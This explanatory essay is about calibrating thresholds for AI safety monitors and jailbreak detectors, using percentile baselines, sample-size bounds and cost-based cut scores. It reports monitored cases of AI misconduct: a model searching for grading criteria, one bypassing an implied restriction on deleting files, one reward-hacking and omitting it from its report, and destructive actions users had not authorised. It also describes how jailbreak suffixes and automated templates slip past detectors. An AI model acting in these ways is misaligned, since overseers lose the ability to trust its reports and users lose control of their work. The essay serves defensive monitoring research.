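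Anthropic started with a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, evaluation awareness (the model representing that someone is testing it) and reward hacking (getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading). An automated process built pairs of texts that differed in one concept and used them to find the matching SAE features. The SAE took its input from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Researchers also added features they had noticed while investigating individual transcripts.

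They then sampled training transcripts at intervals and recorded each feature's maximum activation on each transcript. If the maximum was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set, the system flagged the transcript. A percentile threshold makes sense because features have different scales. An activation of 5 might be routine for one feature and very rare for another, but the 99th percentile is equally rare for both.

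Most of the judgement came after the transcripts were flagged. A process built on Claude, Anthropic's model, sorted them into clusters. Anthropic discarded clusters in which a feature had activated for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a deceitful character. It then filtered the remaining clusters for notable or concerning behaviour, and people reviewed the worst of them.

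In one flagged episode, the model searched the filesystem for anything about how its task would be scored and eventually found files containing the grading criteria. A feature that Anthropic labels "strategic manipulation" activated during the search.

In another episode, the model had to make a code change that involved deleting files. A bug in the training setup left it without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. While it considered this workaround, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" activated. The solution was valid, but Anthropic was concerned that rewarding it might teach the model to ignore an implied restriction even though it internally represented doing so as morally wrong, and that this habit could spread to other situations.

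These cases show that the pipeline can find things worth investigating, and Anthropic claims only that. The account describes a few examples out of many and leaves out how many transcripts the system flagged, how many of those mattered, and the size and makeup of the calibration set. If that set contained mostly short chats, long coding sessions could exceed its 99th percentile far more than 1% of the time, because a maximum over more tokens tends to be higher. Anthropic could measure how much the threshold contributed by putting a random sample of unflagged transcripts through the same review and comparing the results.

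### How later models changed the rule

Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 states the 99th-percentile rule in the same words. Reviewers who followed the flags found transcripts in which the model kept switching between candidate answers, or built its solution around a narrow test case instead of doing what the task specified. Anthropic also tried the reverse, starting with transcripts already flagged for bad behaviour and then examining the activations.

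By June, the description no longer included a percentile. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, researchers trained probes for the areas of concern and ran them on every transcript during most of post-training. Reviewers then looked at the "top-flagged" transcripts. This method is still norm-referenced, since whether a transcript ranks near the top depends on the other transcripts.

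The main approach then became the opposite one, which uses behaviour to choose which activations to examine. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, behavioural monitoring selects transcripts, and an AI investigator then reads their activations with a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into short written descriptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, describes the same approach. Neither description includes an activation threshold.

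Selecting transcripts for suspicious behaviour gives reviewers fewer irrelevant ones, but it misses those in which everything visible looks fine. The model that emptied the files had produced a valid solution, and a monitor that read only its text might well have passed the transcript.

### What a percentile flag guarantees

A quantile rule makes the workload predictable if new transcripts resemble the calibration set. A team that samples 50,000 transcripts a week can then expect about 500 flags from one feature at the 99th percentile, and more if it monitors more features. But new transcripts may not resemble the calibration set. In one of Gao's experiments, thresholds intended for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates between 18.7% and 20.0% on the test tasks.

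About 1% of the calibration set exceeds the threshold even if all of it is harmless, so a flag does not guarantee that something is wrong. If the rule flags well over 1% of new cases, the new cases as a group differ from the baseline, though the difference may be harmless.

A feature's label is also not enough to determine whether a high activation is concerning. Anthropic found that features related to transgressive actions made those actions more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, apparently because representing an action as a transgression can also lead the model to refuse. A high activation could therefore accompany either a transgression or a refusal.

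A probe can also flag a real problem that its label doesn't suggest. While monitoring Mythos 5, Anthropic found that a probe for "feeling bored" had flagged a case of reward hacking. The model had completed a programming task by using a finished solution from the repository's history, and didn't mention this in its report. The flag was useful, but the meaning of a high boredom score could not have justified it.

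How informative the flagged share is depends on when the operator computes the percentile. Consider two batches of 10,000 transcripts, one entirely harmless and one with 3,000 concerning transcripts. Suppose the monitor flags 1% of harmless transcripts and 40% of concerning ones at a threshold set earlier on harmless transcripts. It then flags 100 transcripts in the first batch and 1,270 in the second (1,200 concerning and 70 harmless), so the operator can see that something has changed.

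If the operator instead recomputes the 99th percentile on each batch, the monitor flags 100 transcripts both times and misses at least 2,900 of the concerning transcripts in the second batch. Recomputing the threshold keeps the workload steady, but the operator can no longer tell from the number of alarms that concerning transcripts have become more common.

### When no safe level is known

Someone may still prefer a percentile because no absolute level is defensible. The CDC faced this problem with lead in children's blood. From 1991, it treated 10 micrograms per decilitre as a "level of concern". Later studies linked levels below this to lower IQ scores, and researchers could not identify a safe level. Any new absolute threshold would have implied that children below it were safe.

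In 2012, the CDC replaced its "level of concern" with a reference value based on the 97.5th percentile of blood lead among US children aged one to five. The value was initially 5 micrograms per decilitre, and the CDC lowered it to 3.5 in 2021, after children's levels had fallen. A child above the reference value has more lead in their blood than nearly all others of that age, so doctors and health departments have a reason to look for the source. A child just below it is not necessarily safe.

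A team monitoring a model is in a similar position when it has a feature for deception but doesn't know what level of activation is dangerous. It can investigate the highest scores first and learn from what it finds. This also works for misbehaviour that the team has never seen and could not have provoked in an experiment.

But the CDC had evidence that monitoring teams usually lack. More lead does more harm, so the children with the highest levels have the most to gain from intervention. Nobody has shown that a transcript in the 99.9th percentile for "strategic manipulation" is worse than one in the 95th. In Karne's experiment, a team that reviewed only the top scores would have spent most of its time on requests that the model had refused. Reviewing some lower-scoring cases as well is therefore worthwhile, at least until the team knows whether higher-scoring transcripts are worse.

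### How many harmless cases are enough

A calibration set is a sample, so a threshold computed from it can be too low by chance. Suppose an operator wants to flag at most 1% of harmless cases. The operator doesn't know the score $t^*$ that exactly 1% of all harmless cases exceed. The most cautious threshold the data allow is the highest score in the calibration set.

This threshold is too low only if every case in the calibration set scored below $t^*$. A single harmless case does so with probability 0.99. If the $m$ cases are independent, they all do so with probability $0.99^m$. For a general limit α, the operator can be 95% confident that the threshold is high enough if

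$$(1-\alpha)^m \le 0.05, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

Both logarithms are negative, so the inequality reverses when the operator divides by $\log(1-\alpha)$. Rounding up gives the minimum number of cases:

| Limit on false alarms | Independent harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Reducing the limit tenfold requires roughly ten times as many cases. The calculation holds for a distribution of any shape, including one with heavy tails. "95% confident" means that if many operators each drew their own calibration set, at least 95% of them would get a threshold that met the limit.

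With more data, the operator can use a lower score as the threshold and catch more of the concerning cases. The $r$-th highest score is too low only if fewer than $r$ of the calibration cases exceeded $t^*$, and the probability of that is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{r-1}\binom{m}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{m-j}$$

Gao's procedure is equivalent to choosing the largest $r$ for which this is at most 5%. For a 1% limit, an operator needs 473 cases to use the second-highest score and 628 to use the third-highest. The average false-positive rate of such a threshold is $r/(m+1)$, which approaches the limit as the calibration set grows:

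| Harmless cases | Threshold for a 1% limit | Average false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | Highest score | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 5th-highest score | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 84th-highest score | 0.84% |

With only 299 cases, the operator typically allows a third of the false alarms that the limit permits, and loses any detections that a looser threshold would have added.

The ordinary quantile rule makes no such allowance for chance. On the 200 Dolly prompts, its 1% threshold is the third-highest score, which has a 68% probability of being too low to hold the false-positive rate to 1%. The average rate at that threshold is 1.5%. Even the highest of 200 scores would be too low 13% of the time. Tehabsim and colleagues measured false alarms on separate prompts, which is a direct way to discover such an error. In a pipeline like Anthropic's, where the percentile only determines how much there is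 to review, flagging 1.5% instead of 1% is a minor nuisance. It is more serious if the monitor blocks users' requests and the operator has promised a limit on false positives.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all harmless traffic. Gao points out that one kind of task could have a much higher false-alarm rate. The operator would need enough cases of that kind to set a limit for it.

The cases must be independent, so the number of rows in a dataset often overstates the sample size. Suppose an operator runs an agent ten times on each of 30 harmless tasks. The resulting 300 rows would be enough for a 1% limit if they were independent. But if the ten attempts at each task get nearly the same score, the operator has effectively sampled only 30 scores. The probability that none of them exceeds $t^*$ is $0.99^{30}$, or 74%, instead of the intended 5%. More attempts at the same tasks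 wouldn't help, because the operator needs scores from other tasks.

Gao handles this by giving each task the highest score among its harmless attempts and counting tasks instead of attempts, which can leave very few cases. On ST-WebAgentBench, a test of agents that carry out tasks on websites, Gao's activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, but only 23 independent harmless cases were available for calibration. Limiting false positives to even 10% requires 29 cases, so Gao set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao did not count the resulting false-positive rate of zero as a success.

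## Choosing the baseline population

The share of cases a threshold flags can vary widely between populations. Kramár and colleagues tested one of their cyberattack probes on several sets of harmless prompts at a fixed threshold. The probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, 6.7% of questions about cybersecurity and 11.5% of multi-turn security conversations. A developer who wants to flag 1% of harmless cases would therefore get a different threshold from each set, and has to choose which set to use as the baseline.

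There are six main candidates:

| Baseline population | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Curated harmless prompts | Easy to get and very likely harmless | Tidier than what users write |
| Real user traffic | Resembles what the monitor will score | Includes some concerning cases |
| Traffic from the same type of task | Removes differences that come only from the task | Requires enough cases of each type |
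| The model's own earlier behaviour | Same activations, similar work | Treats a long-standing fault as normal |
| An earlier version of the model | May predate a fault that training introduced | Activations may not be comparable |
| Hand-picked harmless cases that look bad | Reveals where false alarms cluster | Far more suspicious than ordinary traffic |

The hand-picked cases, usually called hard negatives, are better for testing a threshold than for setting one. Kramár and colleagues had security experts collect theirs, which include questions about how a famous data breach happened and requests to check code for vulnerabilities. The researchers used these prompts for training and testing, but chose the threshold using ordinary prompts and real attacks. Their overall test score weights the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts 25 times as heavily as the rate on hard negatives, because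 they wanted the probe almost never to flag an ordinary user but could accept it sometimes flagging a security question.

Setting the threshold on harmless cases that look very suspicious can make a monitor useless. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested text-based detectors of planted instructions on the kinds of documents where attackers hide them. One detector scored the harmless documents so high that keeping false alarms at 1% required the maximum threshold, at which it missed over 98% of the attacks. No choice of baseline would help, because the detector's scores don't separate harmless documents from attacks. Another detector in the same tests did separate them, and its only problem was a misplaced threshold, which a better baseline can fix.

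Baselines from the same type of task are most useful when normal scores vary between tasks. In *SpecGuard* (2026), a backdoor detector's normal scores differed between chat, mathematics, code and summarisation.

### Curated prompts and real users

Curated prompts are the most convenient baseline, and Tehabsim and colleagues measured how misleading they can be. They tested four jailbreak detectors that use a model's internals. MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of stored examples, layer by layer. GradSafe makes a similar comparison using gradients, which describe how the model's parameters would change in response to the prompt. HiddenDetect checks the activations for signs of refusal, and the fourth detector is a linear probe. For comparison, they also tested windowed perplexity, a text-only measure of how improbable a prompt's wording is.

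They ran all five on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. After setting every threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly, they measured how many harmless prompts it flagged in ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users:

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
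| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

On WildChat, a second collection from real users, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had rates above 5%. That count slightly overstates the problem, because one of the 19 was at 5.2%, and with only 200 calibration prompts, chance could produce a rate of up to about 9%. But most combinations were above 9%, even after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

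The small calibration set was not the main cause. When the researchers set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat, it flagged fewer harmless users than the Dolly threshold did. A few suspicious users were not responsible either, because removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little.

Part of the explanation is that Dolly had also supplied 300 of the 800 harmless examples used to build MTK and the linear probe. The researchers had removed prompts that appeared in both sets, but the remaining Dolly prompts still resembled those examples and got unusually low scores, which lowered the threshold. This can't be the whole explanation, because windowed perplexity uses no stored examples and also flagged too many real users on all four models. Real users write differently from the people who write prompts for a curated dataset. Thresholds set on either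 collection of real prompts worked better on the other collection than Dolly's thresholds did, though still not perfectly.

### What recalibration revealed

Tehabsim and colleagues then set the thresholds on ToxicChat instead. MTK's false-positive rate on new ToxicChat prompts fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%. Its detection rate, averaged over twelve families of jailbreak, also fell, from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. The earlier detection rates were high partly because the monitor was flagging so many prompts.

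The averages hide some families that MTK hardly detected. One is SAA, which adds a specially constructed suffix to a harmful request. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA but caught only 0.2% of the prompts. On Llama-2, it had an AUROC of 0.902 for requests translated into Zulu but caught only 3.4% of them. On Mistral, it caught every SAA prompt but only 10.8% of those from AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak templates automatically.

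The SAA prompts were all versions of a single request, so the researchers built 850 more from different harmful requests. On Llama-3, MTK caught 0.7% of these, but it caught 96.9% of the same requests without the suffix, so the suffix hid them.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch almost no attacks if the attacks score higher than most harmless prompts but just below the threshold. On Llama-2, loosening the threshold raised the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% and the detection rate for SAA from 11.4% to 100%. The researchers measured the false-positive rates on 500 harmless prompts, so the looser threshold added 11 false alarms. An operator should check detection rates just above and below the chosen threshold, because a slightly different calibration sample could have given the opposite result.

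At a 1% limit, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. Windowed perplexity, a simple text check, did much worse overall but caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, so it can catch some attacks that activation-based detectors miss.

These rates count attack prompts, whether or not the attack worked. When the researchers read 40 responses that an automated grader had marked as harmful, only three gave harmful help that someone could act on. So the number of missed prompts is a weak measure of how much harm got through.

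### Calibration data and reference data

Two datasets affect whether a detector flags a prompt. The developer builds the score from examples called reference data, so changing them can alter which prompts score highest. Calibration data determine the threshold, and changing them does not change any scores.

MTK makes the effect of reference data easy to follow. It stores 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts, called anchors. At each layer, it sorts them by their distance from the new prompt and finds the $k$ nearest harmless ones. If $m_j$ is the number of harmful anchors that are closer than the $j$-th nearest harmless anchor, the layer's value is

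$$r = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j$$

This is the average position of those harmless anchors in the sorted list. Suppose $k = 3$ and the nearest harmless anchors are in first, third and seventh place. Then the $m_j$ are 0, 1 and 4, and $r = 2 + 5/3$, or about 3.7, which is the average of 1, 3 and 7. MTK calculates $r$ at successive layers and gives a high score to prompts whose sequence of values is unusual for a harmless prompt.

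MTK's score is norm-referenced even before anyone chooses a threshold. It measures how unusual a prompt is, which may not match how harmful it is. On three of the four models, SAA prompts had fewer harmful anchors near the top of the list than harmless prompts did.

Tehabsim and colleagues tested the effect of the anchors directly. Of the 800 harmful anchors, 600 came from one dataset, and they replaced 200 of these with prompts built like SAA attacks. None of the new anchors appeared in the test. After each change they recomputed the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. The table gives detection rates before and after, averaged over three sets of anchors:

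| Model | SAA, before | SAA, after | Other 11 families, before | Other 11 families, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

As a control, they replaced the same 200 anchors with ordinary harmful prompts from the original dataset. Detection of SAA on Llama-3 stayed at 0.2%, so the improvement came from the kind of anchor, not the replacement itself.

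Detection of the other attack families fell on every model. On Llama-3, it fell by about six percentage points, which many operators would accept. On Mistral, the change nearly eliminated detection of the other families and also made detection of SAA worse. A developer who adds examples of a new attack therefore has to retest the old attacks, even if the false-positive rate is still on target.

Detection also depends on which anchors are randomly drawn. On Mistral, a different draw could move detection of the same SAA prompts anywhere from 0% to 100%. The researchers tried about 50 random seeds on each model, and those in MTK's public release gave the best or second-best average AUROC. The released version's results are therefore better than a typical draw would give.

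### Two pools of real traffic

Even with real traffic, the choice of source affects how often a monitor flags harmless prompts. Karne set seven monitors' thresholds to flag 1% of harmless WildChat prompts, then applied them to harmless prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of real conversations. The monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of the LMSYS prompts. When the thresholds were set to flag 1% of harmless LMSYS prompts instead, the monitors flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of harmless WildChat prompts.

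Karne filtered both pools the same way, but they still differed in several ways. English made up 46% of the WildChat prompts and 79% of the LMSYS ones, and 28% of the LMSYS prompts contained placeholders in place of personal information. The comparison doesn't show which difference mattered, but the placeholders are a reason for caution because an operator's live traffic wouldn't contain them.

The choice of pool also affected how many dangerous requests the probes missed, even though both thresholds could accurately be described as having a "1% false-positive rate on real users". Gemma refused 344 of Karne's harmful requests when they were blunt but answered them when the wording was softer. Of these, an attention probe (which learns how much weight to give each token) missed 259 with the WildChat threshold and 328 with the LMSYS threshold. The linear probe missed 270 and 326, respectively.

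A shared public pool is still valuable for comparing monitors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares probes with other classifiers at thresholds where each refuses 0.1% of WildChat, so none gains an advantage by refusing more. The refusal rate on an operator's own traffic may differ, and estimating it requires a sample of that traffic.

### Separate thresholds for different groups

If one threshold produces different false-positive rates in different groups, an operator could set a separate threshold for each group. For example, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a text classifier for harmful content, reports false-positive rates at a single threshold that were well above the English rate for every non-English language group.

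Suppose a service has 9,000 harmless conversations in English and 1,000 in other languages. A single threshold flags 0.5% of the English conversations and 5.5% of the others, producing 45 false alarms in English and 55 in other languages. The overall false alarm rate is 1%, but more than half of the false alarms come from a tenth of the conversations. Setting a separate threshold at each group's 99th percentile would produce 90 false alarms in English and 10 in other languages. This is fairer to users, and reviewers would no longer spend most of their time on one small group.

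Whether separate thresholds are also safe depends on why the scores differ. If a language raises the scores of harmless and harmful conversations alike, a higher threshold corrects for a flaw in the monitor. The results for the smaller version of HaloGuard are consistent with this, since it also missed fewer harmful prompts in every other language group than in English. Separate thresholds would reduce false alarms but lose some of those extra detections.

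But a group may also score higher because it contains more of the behaviour that the monitor is supposed to catch. For example, a model might tamper with tests in 4% of its coding tasks and almost never do anything comparable in ordinary chat. A threshold set at the 99th percentile of all its coding tasks, including those with tampering, would flag only 1% of them, so it could catch at most a quarter of the tampering.

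To distinguish these cases, an operator has to check what happened in conversations with similar scores in each group. If tampering is as common in coding conversations that score 3 as in chat conversations that score 3, the groups should share a threshold, even if one produces more alarms. Separate thresholds are justified when the same score corresponds to different rates of tampering.

### Bone density and the disappearing disorder

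Doctors face the same choice when they measure bone density. Bones lose mineral with age and break more easily, and a scanner measures how much is left. A doctor can compare the result with that of young adults, which gives a T-score, or with that of people of the patient's own age, which gives a Z-score:

$$T = \frac{x - \mu_{\text{young}}}{\sigma_{\text{young}}} \qquad\qquad Z = \frac{x - \mu_{\text{age}}}{\sigma_{\text{age}}}$$

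Here $x$ is the patient's bone density, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the comparison group. Under the International Society for Clinical Densitometry's *Official Positions*, doctors can diagnose osteoporosis in postmenopausal women and in men over 50 when the T-score is −2.5 or lower. The comparison group for the hip is white women aged 20 to 29 from a US survey, whatever the patient's sex or ethnicity.

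Take an 80-year-old woman with a density of 0.56 grams per square centimetre. Suppose that young women average 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.12, and women of 80 average 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.11. (The figures are illustrative.) Then

$$T = \frac{0.56-0.86}{0.12} = -2.5 \qquad\qquad Z = \frac{0.56-0.62}{0.11} \approx -0.5$$

She has osteoporosis by the first score but is ordinary for her age by the second. If bone densities follow a normal curve, about 29% of 80-year-old women are at or below her level. ISCD describes a Z-score of −2.0 or lower as "below the expected range for age", but only about 2.3% of these women would score that low. That share would stay the same if they all lost another tenth of their bone and the norms were updated. The age-based cutoff therefore misses most cases of a disorder that affects more than a quarter of the group.

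Binney (2022), in *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture*, traces how doctors came to accept comparing old women with young ones. The purpose of the scan was to find people likely to break a bone, and many specialists rejected age-adjusted norms because an old person's risk of fracture can be normal for their age and still be high. Doctors knew the comparison was odd. Some were uncomfortable with a disease that nearly everyone would get by living long enough, and members of the public in a focus group found the lack of an age adjustment strange.

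Specialists used the same reasoning to choose the norms for men. Men's bones measure denser than women's on these scanners, on average, so a man compared with other men would be diagnosed at a higher density than a woman would. Yet men and women with the same measured density have about the same risk of fracture. Specialists therefore decided to compare older men with young women too, which gives both sexes the same threshold. This is a medical application of the test for separate group thresholds, which is whether the same reading carries the same risk in each group.

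If risk is what matters, doctors could in principle use bone density alone, without a comparison group. Binney explains that they keep the group partly because scanners from different manufacturers give different readings for the same patient. Counting standard deviations from a young average makes the readings comparable, much as it does for probes with different scales. The young women provide the unit of measurement but don't determine the threshold of −2.5, which the World Health Organization chose as a compromise. It would include about 30% of postmenopausal women, which was close to their lifetime risk of a fracture.

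Some doctors still object that this choice gives a diagnosis to many people who will never break a bone. It also misses many who will, since most of these fractures occur in people whose density is well above the threshold. The WHO had considered basing the threshold on patients with fractures instead, for instance by setting it two standard deviations above their average density. That would not have solved the problem, because the densities of people who do and don't break bones overlap too much for any threshold to separate them.

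### A model compared with itself

Comparing a model only with transcripts from its own training run is like comparing an 80-year-old only with other 80-year-olds. If the model has learned in training to look for grading files in a tenth of its tasks, a high score for that behaviour is no longer unusual. The 99th-percentile rule for Mythos Preview would have this weakness if Anthropic took its calibration set from the same stage of the same run. The rule could then find tasks in which the model was more manipulative than usual, but it couldn't show that the model had become more manipulative overall.

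A baseline drawn from the model's earlier behaviour, such as transcripts from the first week of training, would make later changes visible, but everything the model already did that week would still count as normal.

An earlier version of the model is the closest equivalent to a young adult, but it might not have been healthy either. Anthropic investigated cases where versions of Mythos Preview took destructive actions users hadn't authorised, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work. Some of these behaviours became more common during post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into an assistant, but many were already present before it.

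Training changes a model's activations, so a direction that represents deception in the final version might represent something slightly different in an earlier one. Developers can partly check for this by giving both versions the same text, which also ensures that differences in scores don't come from different tasks. Anthropic did this for directions that represent emotions and found mostly similar activations before and after post-training. That is encouraging for those directions, but developers would have to repeat the check for any others.

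The alternative is to choose transcripts by what the model did in them, regardless of which version produced them. Reviewers could read a few hundred and keep those in which the model did nothing wrong. This gives a reference group that people have checked, though checking takes work and depends on reviewers recognising misbehaviour.

### Concerning cases hidden in the baseline

Few operators can read their whole baseline, so some concerning cases will usually remain in it. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the baseline is concerning, and the operator sets the threshold so that a share $\alpha$ of the whole baseline exceeds it. These flagged cases consist of concerning and harmless ones:

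$$\alpha = \varepsilon \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\varepsilon)\cdot \text{FPR}$$

The second term can't be negative, so

$$\text{TPR} \le \frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon}$$

If 5% of the baseline is concerning and the threshold is the baseline's 99th percentile, the monitor can catch at most 20% of such cases. Even a perfect probe has this limit, because the concerning cases would fill the top 5% of the baseline and only the top 1% exceeds the threshold. The effect is small when concerning cases are much rarer than $\alpha$. For example, with $\alpha$ at 1%, $\varepsilon$ at 0.1% and a detection rate of 60%, the false-positive rate is 0.94% instead of 1%.

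Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured how many detections are lost to a contaminated baseline in experiments with images. The normal images came from one dataset and the outliers from six others. With a target false-positive rate of 1% and a baseline containing 5% outliers, the actual false-positive rate was only 0.4%. With a clean baseline, the method would have detected nearly twice as many outliers.

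Cleaning the baseline by deleting its highest scores can set the threshold too low. When Bashari and colleagues removed the top 5%, they also removed normal images that happened to score high, and the false-positive rate rose to 3.6%. Similarly, if an operator cleans chat data with an automatic toxicity filter that also removes harmless crime stories and medical questions, the monitor will flag too many of them in live traffic.

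Having a person label the 50 highest-scoring cases and delete only the real outliers worked better. This recovered about four-fifths of the lost detections when 5% of the baseline was contaminated, and all of them when 1% was. The false-positive rate stayed within the 1% target. Labelling 50 random cases and using only the clean ones was useless at this target, because 50 cases are too few to set a threshold for a 1% rate. A monitoring team would need perhaps a day or two to read the top 50 transcripts in its baseline, and would also learn what its highest-scoring transcripts look like.

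This method finds only the concerning cases that the monitor already scores highly. Karne's softly worded requests and the SAA prompts on Llama-3 would mostly stay in the baseline, because they score too low for anyone to check. They do little to raise the threshold, but leaving them there treats them as harmless. A team that also labels a random sample has some chance of noticing them.

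## Setting a threshold from what a score means

A team that has labelled some of its transcripts can use the labels to clean its baseline and also to find out how often conversations with a given score are concerning. It can then set the threshold where that share is high enough to justify an alarm.

### Contrasting groups

The most direct method needs a group of concerning cases and a group of harmless ones. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, describe the school version, in which judges sort pupils into qualified and unqualified and the pass mark goes where the two are equally common. A monitoring team could follow similar steps:

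1. Reviewers agree on what makes a conversation concerning.
2. They read a sample of conversations and label each one without seeing its score.
3. The team counts the concerning and harmless conversations in each score band, and smooths the counts if they zigzag because the sample is small.
4. It finds the score where the two distributions cross, then adjusts for the base rate and the costs of mistakes.

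Zieky and Perie want to hide the scores from judges, who may otherwise use the first few pupils' scores as a standard for everyone else. A reviewer who knows that a conversation scored high may also read it more suspiciously, and the label then partly reflects the monitor's score.

Suppose a team labels 1,000 harmless and 100 concerning conversations and gets the shares in the table (the numbers are invented). The last three columns show what to expect among 10,000 live conversations if 1% of live traffic is concerning.

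| Score | Share of harmless group | Share of concerning group | Harmless, live | Concerning, live | Concerning share of band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 50% | 2% | 4,950 | 2 | 0.04% |
| 0 to 1 | 30% | 8% | 2,970 | 8 | 0.3% |
| 1 to 2 | 14% | 20% | 1,386 | 20 | 1.4% |
| 2 to 3 | 5% | 30% | 495 | 30 | 5.7% |
| 3 to 4 | 0.9% | 25% | 89 | 25 | 22% |
| Above 4 | 0.1% | 15% | 10 | 15 | 60% |

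The distributions cross at a score of about 1. A threshold there catches 90% of the concerning conversations but also flags 20% of the harmless ones, so the team would get 1,980 false alarms along with 90 correct ones.

Setting the threshold at the crossing point assumes that the two groups are equally common. In live traffic, concerning conversations outnumber the others only above a score of 4. A threshold of 4 gives the fewest total mistakes, 95, of which 10 are false alarms and 85 are misses. A team with no monitor would make only 100. Counting misses and false alarms equally therefore makes the monitor look nearly worthless, so the team has to decide how much worse a miss is.

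The method is also sensitive to how judges label doubtful cases. Shepard points out that if judges put marginal pupils in the unqualified group, that group's scores spread upwards and the pass mark rises. In the table, suppose reviewers had doubts about 10 of the 20 concerning conversations that scored between 1 and 2, and labelled them harmless. That band would then hold 11% of the concerning group and 15% of the harmless group, and the crossing point would move from 1 to 2. Relabelling 10 of the 1,100 conversations would cut the share of harmless conversations flagged from 20% to 6%.

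Shepard also describes the method failing on New Jersey's 11th-grade mathematics test, where the two groups' scores overlapped so much that the calculated pass mark passed every pupil. This may have happened because the weakest pupils had already dropped out of school, leaving marginal ones in the "unqualified" group. An AI provider that bans users for blatant requests could have the same problem, because its recent traffic would contain mostly subtler cases.

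### The probability that justifies an alarm

Let $p$ be the probability that a conversation with a given score is concerning, $c_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. Flagging the conversation is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,c_{FP} < p\,c_{FN}$$

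Adding $p\,c_{FP}$ to both sides and dividing by the sum of the costs gives

$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the team should flag conversations that are more likely concerning than not. If a miss is 20 times as bad, it should flag any conversation with a probability of being concerning above 1/21, or 4.8%, which in the table means every score above 2. When each miss is counted as 20 false alarms, the total is 1,194 at a threshold of 2, compared with 2,180 at 1, 1,299 at 3 and 1,710 at 4.

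The uncorrected crossing point, a threshold of 1, is best under this formula if a miss is about 99 times as bad as a false alarm, because that ratio offsets the 99 harmless conversations for each concerning one.

Zieky and Perie use the same reasoning for exams. If passing an unqualified candidate is twice as bad as failing a qualified one, the pass mark should be at the score where 67% of candidates are qualified. If it is three times as bad, the pass mark should be where 75% are. They also suggest a way to find the ratio without asking anyone for a number. A judge imagines 100 people, 50 of them qualified, who must all pass or all fail. If the judge would fail them, the judge considers a group with 70 qualified people, and keeps adjusting the number until the choice is too close to make. A monitoring team could ask how many concerning conversations a batch of 100 would need to contain to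 be worth reading in full.

A review takes the same time whether or not it finds anything, so its cost has to be counted in both cases. Suppose a review costs \$10 and prevents \$1,000 of harm if the conversation is concerning. Reviewing is worthwhile when $1{,}000p > 10$, so the threshold is 1%. The formula gives this threshold only if $c_{FN}$ is \$990, the harm prevented minus the cost of the review.

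The objection that all cut scores are arbitrary applies to these costs too.

### Turning a score into a probability

The formula requires a calibrated probability. McKenzie and colleagues checked their probes' calibration by grouping test cases by probe output and comparing each group's outputs with the ratings OpenAI's GPT-4o had given the same cases. The probes mostly underestimated the stakes. Calibration varied between datasets and was especially poor on two, one of doctor–patient dialogues and one about mental health. The language models they tested as alternative monitors were also fairly badly calibrated.

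In a summary of this work posted on the forum LessWrong, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues say that poor calibration is not necessarily a problem for a first filter, but that decisions affecting users would require a correction. The usual correction is to fit a rising curve to labelled cases, where the curve gives the share of cases that are concerning at each score. The last column of the earlier table is a rough version of this curve.

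Even a perfectly calibrated output would be misleading if the share of high-stakes cases in the test data differed from the share in live traffic. McKenzie and colleagues' test sets were half high-stakes. On such data, a calibrated output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a case is high-stakes. If only 1% of live traffic is high-stakes, dividing those odds by 99 gives a probability of about 8%. An operator who wants to flag conversations with a true probability above 4.8% should therefore set the threshold on the probe's output at 0.83. Setting it at 0.048, which looks like the obvious reading of the formula, would flag any conversation with a true probability above about 0.05%.

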